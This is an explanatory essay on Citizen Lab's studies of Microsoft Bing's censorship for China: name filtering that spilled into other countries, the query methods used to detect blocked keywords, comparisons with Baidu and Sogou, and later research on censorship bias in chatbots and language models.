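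Another possibility is that Microsoft censored abroad to please the Chinese government. Citizen Lab is cautious about this too, because it had no evidence of such a concession and Microsoft had quickly restored the "tank man" images in 2021. Citizen Lab also argues that the changing set of names looks more like a side effect of a complex system than a policy. But the names changed over time in China as well, where Microsoft censors on purpose, so inconsistency is not much evidence of an accident.

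The two remaining hypotheses attribute the missing suggestions to Bing's search logs. If Bing hides a dissident's name from people in China, fewer of them will search for it. If Bing then uses their searches to produce suggestions for everyone, the name could appear less in suggestions elsewhere too. Users in China might also avoid risky searches on their own, with the same effect. Either hypothesis could account for Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, but not for Xi Jinping, whose name people in China have no reason to avoid and can search for without a suggestion. The apostrophes also count against both hypotheses, since a shortage of searches would not remove a name and leave its possessive.

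CNET attributes a simpler explanation than any of these to Microsoft, that settings for China were mistakenly applied to people elsewhere. This would explain why leaders and dissidents disappeared together, since Chinese censors treat both as sensitive, and it fits the signs of a filter. Bloomberg's sources later blamed a similar accident, involving Microsoft's China blacklist, for the missing "tank man" images. A mistake of this kind seems the most likely explanation, but it is incomplete. The Windows Start menu filtered "xi j" for the United States but not for Canada, which would not happen if a single list had been turned on worldwide. A more complicated fault might explain the difference, but Microsoft has not described one. The company had also blamed errors in 2014 and 2021, and blaming another does not explain why they keep happening.

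### Can one search engine keep two sets of rules?

Citizen Lab concluded more broadly that a platform "cannot facilitate free speech" for some users while heavily censoring others, citing earlier failures as evidence. Microsoft's Chinese version of Skype censored and monitored messages between people in China and their contacts abroad, and its logs of private messages leaked online. The Chinese messaging platform WeChat monitored conversations among users outside China to train the system that censors users in China. Apple applied mainland political rules to the engravings that customers in Taiwan could order on its products.

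These cases show that such censorship often spreads, but not that it has to. Some spillover is unavoidable in a conversation between Beijing and Toronto because one of the users is censored, but two people using a search engine need never interact. After Citizen Lab reported that Apple was censoring engravings in Taiwan, Apple stopped doing so there but continued in Hong Kong. The best counterexample is in Citizen Lab's later study, *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023), which reports that Bing was the only one of eight platforms to limit the censorship of search results to people in mainland China. The study did not retest suggestions, but it shows that Microsoft could contain at least one kind of censorship.

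Knockel argued more narrowly that if Microsoft had never censored for China, there would have been "no way" for that censorship to spill into other regions (quoted in Thubron, *Report says Microsoft is censoring politically sensitive Chinese names in the US*). This is true, and it leads to the first of the study's two proposed remedies, that Microsoft end political censorship in China altogether. The researchers acknowledge that this would break Chinese law and endanger Microsoft's business there. In practice, Microsoft would probably have to withdraw Bing. *US Senator Urges Microsoft to Pull Bing Out of China* (Gallagher, 2024) reports that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, urged the company to consider doing so in March 2024. Microsoft answers that people in China would lose the uncensored information that Bing still gives them.

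The alternative is to split Bing into two entirely separate operations, as Microsoft had recently done with its professional network LinkedIn. Users outside China would no longer depend on a system built to satisfy Chinese regulators. Citizen Lab admits that the split would fragment the internet further and might cut people in China off from foreign information. It may also fail to keep Chinese censorship from affecting users elsewhere. ByteDance runs Douyin in China and TikTok abroad as separate services, but TikTok's moderators still received instructions to censor Chinese political topics.

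## Measuring and comparing censorship on eight search platforms

Microsoft's case for keeping Bing in China is weaker if Bing filters political searches as heavily as its Chinese rivals do. In *Missing Links*, Citizen Lab compared search censorship on eight platforms. Three are the web search engines Bing, Baidu and Sogou. Four are social media sites: Weibo, the video sites Bilibili and Douyin, and Baidu Zhidao, where users answer each other's questions. The eighth is Jingdong, an online shop similar to Amazon.

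### Telling a filtered search from an empty one

These platforms censor searches in two ways. Under hard censorship, a sensitive query returns no results. Under soft censorship, it returns results only from approved sources. These are mostly state-approved media and government websites on the search engines, and verified accounts on Weibo and Douyin. Soft censorship is harder to notice because the user still sees a full page of results.

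To detect either kind, the researchers used what they call a truism, a query built so that it must return results unless the text placed inside it triggers censorship. On Bing they used two:

- **For hard censorship:** `microsoft | text`, where the bar means "or". Countless pages contain the word "microsoft", so Bing should find something even if the text appears nowhere on the web. If it finds nothing, the text has triggered the filter.
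- **For soft censorship:** `site:microsoft.com (microsoft | text)`, which asks only for pages on Microsoft's own website. Chinese officials are unlikely to have approved that site as a news source, so a soft-censored query returns nothing.

The researchers worded their queries differently for other platforms. On Baidu Zhidao they searched for posts that contained "the" but not the sensitive text, because the site's filter reacted even to excluded words, which Bing's filter ignored. They needed no truism to detect hard censorship on Weibo, Bilibili and Jingdong, since each gives a distinct signal when it blocks a query.

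A truism works in practice but is not a logical certainty. A search for pages that either contain Xi Jinping's name or do not contain it should match every page on the web, but platforms sometimes reported fewer results for it than for the name alone. Some also returned nothing the first time they received a harmless truism. The researchers therefore accepted a censorship rule only after finding it three times in a row, waiting an hour between tests.

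### Finding the words behind a block

Bing accepted test queries of up to 150 bytes, enough for about 50 Chinese characters. When a passage that long triggered the filter, the researchers still had to find out which characters were responsible. Their program did this by repeatedly halving the text. Suppose the passage is ABCDEFGH and the filter blocks anything that contains DE:

1. The program removes the second half. ABCD gets through, so the trigger must extend further.
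2. It restores half of what it removed. The filter blocks ABCDEF.
3. It removes F. The filter still blocks ABCDE, so E is the last character of the trigger.
4. It trims from the front in the same way. The filter blocks DE but not E, so the trigger starts at D.

For 50 characters, this takes about six tests for each end of the trigger. Some rules require several strings, which Citizen Lab calls a keyword combination. The rule "Xi + Jinping + gif", for example, would block any query with those three strings in that order. If the first string the program finds is not enough to trigger the filter, the program keeps it and searches the earlier text for another.

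The method assumes that a blocked string stays blocked whatever surrounds it. This assumption sometimes failed on Bing and Jingdong. Bing soft-censored "89天安门" ("89 Tiananmen") and "1989天安门" but not "989天安门", so the researchers may have missed some of its rules. They would also miss any rule that applies only when it matches the whole query exactly, a kind of rule they once saw with a Weibo hashtag.

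The program reported four hard-censorship rules on Bing, mostly nonsensical strings of sexual terms. Bing's results page attributed the blocks to its mandatory "safe search" filter for China. The researchers suspected that they had triggered a machine-learning system trained to recognise pornographic searches, and left these rules out of the comparison. The study therefore found no evidence of political hard censorship on Bing.

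### Names, old blocklists and the news

In October 2022 the researchers tested 18,863 names of notable people from the earlier study's Wikipedia lists. They found 1,054 names, about one in 18, that at least one platform censored. Weibo censored the most (474). Among the web search engines, Sogou censored the most (282), followed by Baidu (219) and Bing (189).

Platforms that could use soft censorship rarely used hard censorship, perhaps because an empty page might send users to a competitor. Bing hard-censored no names, and Baidu and Sogou each hard-censored only the same two: Xi Jinping's daughter Xi Mingze and Xu Xiaodong, a martial artist critical of China. The overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, since Xu is not an obvious choice.

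The researchers avoided misreading some of the blocks by isolating what triggered them. Weibo censored the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for "Winnie", and Winnie the Pooh is a mocking nickname for Xi Jinping. Bing censored the actress Xi Xue because she shares Xi's surname.

The second experiment, in February 2023, used 505,903 keywords from thousands of blocklists that researchers had found in other Chinese products. The program joined the keywords into one long text and tested it piece by piece. It found 60,774 distinct rules across seven platforms. The researchers could not finish testing Douyin, which kept detecting and banning their program.

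This is an efficient way to find rules, because companies often reuse existing lists and developers sometimes take lists with them to new jobs. But it may favour finding rules that resemble those of Chinese companies. If Microsoft wrote more of its own rules, the experiment would find a smaller share of them.

The third experiment began on 1 January 2023 and was still running when the study came out. Every minute, the program checked 16 news feeds in Mandarin, Cantonese, Tibetan and Uyghur, ranging from the Communist Party's *People's Daily* to Radio Free Asia, and tested new articles on the platforms. The tests showed that Baidu was blocking "arrest warrant + Putin + Xi Jinping", evidently after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March. Bing was filtering the Uyghur words for "freedom" and "our homeland". The researchers usually could not tell whether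 a rule was new or they had only just discovered it.

By all three of these counts, Bing looks the mildest of the web search engines:

| | Sogou | Baidu | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names censored | 282 | 219 | 189 |
| Rules about Xi Jinping or his family (estimated) | 1,845 | 1,722 | 64 |
| Further rules found through news articles by 2 April 2023 | 4,438 | 1,493 | 115 |

### One rule against 559

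Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character 习, Xi's surname. Many targeted puns on his name or insults such as "习baozi", which calls him a steamed bun. Bing had only one rule with that character, but it censored every query containing 习, so it covered everything that Baidu's 559 rules did and much more.

To compare breadth, the researchers gave each rule an impact score, an estimate of how many web pages contain all its keywords. For the rule "习 + 二婚" (Xi and "second marriage"), they searched for both strings in quotation marks and recorded the number of results. They used Bing's Canadian region, where they knew of no Chinese political censorship of search results. They would have preferred to count searches, but the available data covered only common queries and exact matches.

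They then drew 200 rules from each platform at random, with broader rules more likely to be drawn, and sorted them by subject. If 60 of the 200 were political, for example, politics would account for about 30% of that platform's total score.

Weibo had the highest total of the eight platforms, and Sogou had the highest of the three web search engines. Bing's total was slightly lower than Baidu's. Bing scored higher than Baidu on politics and religion but lower on eroticism, illicit goods and other crime. Aitken (2023), in the Fox News story *Bing censored more search results in China than did domestic rival platforms*, wrongly reported that Bing restricted results more than any other platform. Weibo, Sogou and Baidu all scored higher.

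The result for politics is also limited to soft censorship, because the detailed comparison of the search engines doesn't cover hard censorship. Baidu had an estimated 1,332 hard rules about Xi and his family. A user who triggers one of them gets no results, while a Bing user at least gets the official version, a difference the impact score doesn't capture. However, these rules may not make Baidu's censorship much broader if many are as specific as "Canadian nationality + Xi Jinping + eldest sister".

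A bigger problem is that 习 is also part of ordinary words such as 学习 ("study") and 习惯 ("habit"). Its impact score therefore includes a vast number of pages unrelated to Xi, and this one rule could make up much of Bing's political total. If Bing applies the rule to every such word, people in China get only approved websites when they search for study tips. That would be very broad censorship, but most of what it hid would not be political. If Bing makes exceptions for common words, the score exaggerates the rule's reach. Citizen Lab does not discuss these words, though a few searches from inside China could show whether Bing makes exceptions for them.

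Other weaknesses are less one-sided. Adding up the scores counts a page once for every rule it matches, which probably inflates Baidu's total more than Bing's because Baidu has so many overlapping rules. With a sample of 200, the estimated share for a subject that makes up half of a platform's score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The score also counts pages rather than searches, so a rule can score highly even if hardly anyone types the words that trigger it. A count of web pages is only a rough guide to what a rule hides on a shopping or video site.

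The evidence that Bing filters searches about Xi more broadly than Baidu is strong because it comes directly from the rules. The claim that Bing filters political searches as a whole more broadly relies more on the score, and the study shows the size of that difference only in charts.

### The websites that soft censorship lets through

Two search engines can soft-censor the same query and still show results from different websites. To measure this, the researchers took 83 names that all three search engines soft-censored and 326 websites that had appeared in the results for those names. They replaced microsoft.com in the truism with each website to see whether the engine would show it for each name.

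Bing used the same list of 92 approved sites for every name, and 82 of them were news sites. Baidu had two lists, of 70 and 301 sites, with small variations. Sogou had four lists, ranging from 13 to 67 sites. Baidu allowed more sites than Bing on average, but its shorter list had fewer sites than Bing's. The more sensitive names did not get noticeably shorter lists.

When a query contained two names with different lists, the order of the names did not change which list applied. This suggests that the engine checks its rules in a fixed order and stops at the first match. Researchers could use such tests to reconstruct part of that order. If two companies had many of the same rules in the same order, then almost certainly either one copied from the other or both used a common source.

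Bing censored results only for users in mainland China, so Citizen Lab had to test it through a Chinese connection. The researchers could test the other seven platforms from Toronto because those platforms censor results for users everywhere. A Chinese speaker in Canada is therefore better off searching on Bing than on Baidu, though the opposite may be true for some political searches in China.

### Microsoft's answers in 2014 and 2023

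Microsoft told Fox News in April 2023 that it had "not yet been able to fully analyze the findings" and was contacting the researchers for more information. It does not appear to have published a fuller response to the study.

Microsoft had given a more substantial answer to a similar charge nine years earlier. In March 2014, GreatFire's *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship* presented research by Xia Chu, who had run more than 30,000 queries on Bing from inside and outside China. Xia found 139 terms for which Bing showed no results, as well as 329 websites and 1,593 individual web addresses that it never showed to users in China. The blocked sites included the Japanese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish editions of Wikipedia. Bing also hid the blog of He Weifang, a pro-democracy law professor, although it was hosted in China and Baidu listed it.

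Microsoft replied that its policy was to remove results "as narrowly as possible to comply with Chinese law", according to The Next Web's *New research claims that Microsoft’s Bing censors heavily within China* (2014). Microsoft restored the five Wikipedias, but GreatFire said the other 324 sites were still blocked when it published its findings. The findings are good evidence that Bing censored more than it needed to, since Chinese companies were openly showing some of what it hid, but weaker evidence that it censored more than Baidu overall, because Xia catalogued Bing's rules and not Baidu's.

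Since 2014, Bing may have shifted from returning no results for censored queries to returning only approved ones. Xia found 139 terms with no results, while the 2023 study found no political hard censorship, but their methods differed too much to be sure. Microsoft still described its removals as narrow in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that censors every query containing 习.

### Bing's translator and the reaction in Washington

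Citizen Lab next tested five online translation services in China, including Bing's. *Lost in Translation* (2024), presented at a workshop on internet censorship, found 11,634 censorship rules across the five, according to Lantern, a site with machine-generated summaries of censorship research. Only Alibaba's service ever told users that it had blocked something.

Chiu (2024) covered the research for the news site Rest of World in *Microsoft Bing's censorship in China is even "more extreme" than Chinese companies'*. Knockel explained there that if two sentences in a long passage mention Xi, Bing's competitors delete those sentences and translate the rest, while Bing returns a blank. The contrast may be less sharp than this, since Lantern reports that Tencent's translator also withheld its entire output for 15 ways of writing Xi's name. Lantern also reports that Bing checked only the text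 users entered, not the translation. Because most of the rules were in Chinese, people translating into Chinese met less censorship on Bing than on most of the other services.

By then Bing's filtering had become a political issue in the United States. Dirks (2024), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Emile Dirks*, told Congress in February that Bing showed American technology companies could not offer services in China without building in restrictions on expression. Chinese law makes that very likely, but Bing was the only foreign platform in the study, so its example shows only that a foreign company can be stricter than a Chinese one.

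In March, after Bloomberg investigated Bing's blacklist, Democratic Senator Warner said US companies "should not be facilitating PRC censorship", as Gallagher reported. Republican Senator Marco Rubio soon joined the criticism, saying there was no defending such censorship, according to Neowin's *Both Democrats and Republicans blame Microsoft for bending to China's censorship machine*.

### From search engines to chatbots

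*Missing Links* ends by proposing to test chatbots in China with questions that have obvious answers. The idea is based on a question that the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked ChatGPT: what religion will the first Jewish president of the United States be? ChatGPT answered that it was impossible to predict. Citizen Lab suggests that similar questions could reveal a chatbot's political rules. The results would be harder to interpret than those from search truisms, however, because a chatbot can get an obvious question wrong through general caution or plain error.

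Ablove (2026) later used a more direct method in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, intercepting the traffic between five Chinese chatbots and their users. The services sometimes sent nearly complete answers to the user's device before blocking them.

Knockel then studied whether Chinese censorship affects language models that are not required to enforce it. In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, Ahmed and Knockel (2024) proposed asking models the same questions in Simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China, and in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Only the script changes, so differences in wording cannot explain differences in the answers.

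In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) built a classifier that could distinguish text subject to Chinese censorship from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy, then used it on answers from large language models. They found evidence of what they call censorship bias in every model they tested. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese, but when asked in Traditional characters, it described mass detention and genocide.

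Censored text likely reaches the models through their training data. The researchers looked for 326 Chinese government and media websites in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that developers use to train models, and found text from 325 of them. This makes it plausible that models learn from censored text, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from censorship, because people in Taiwan and mainland China would probably write about some of these subjects differently even if nobody censored them.
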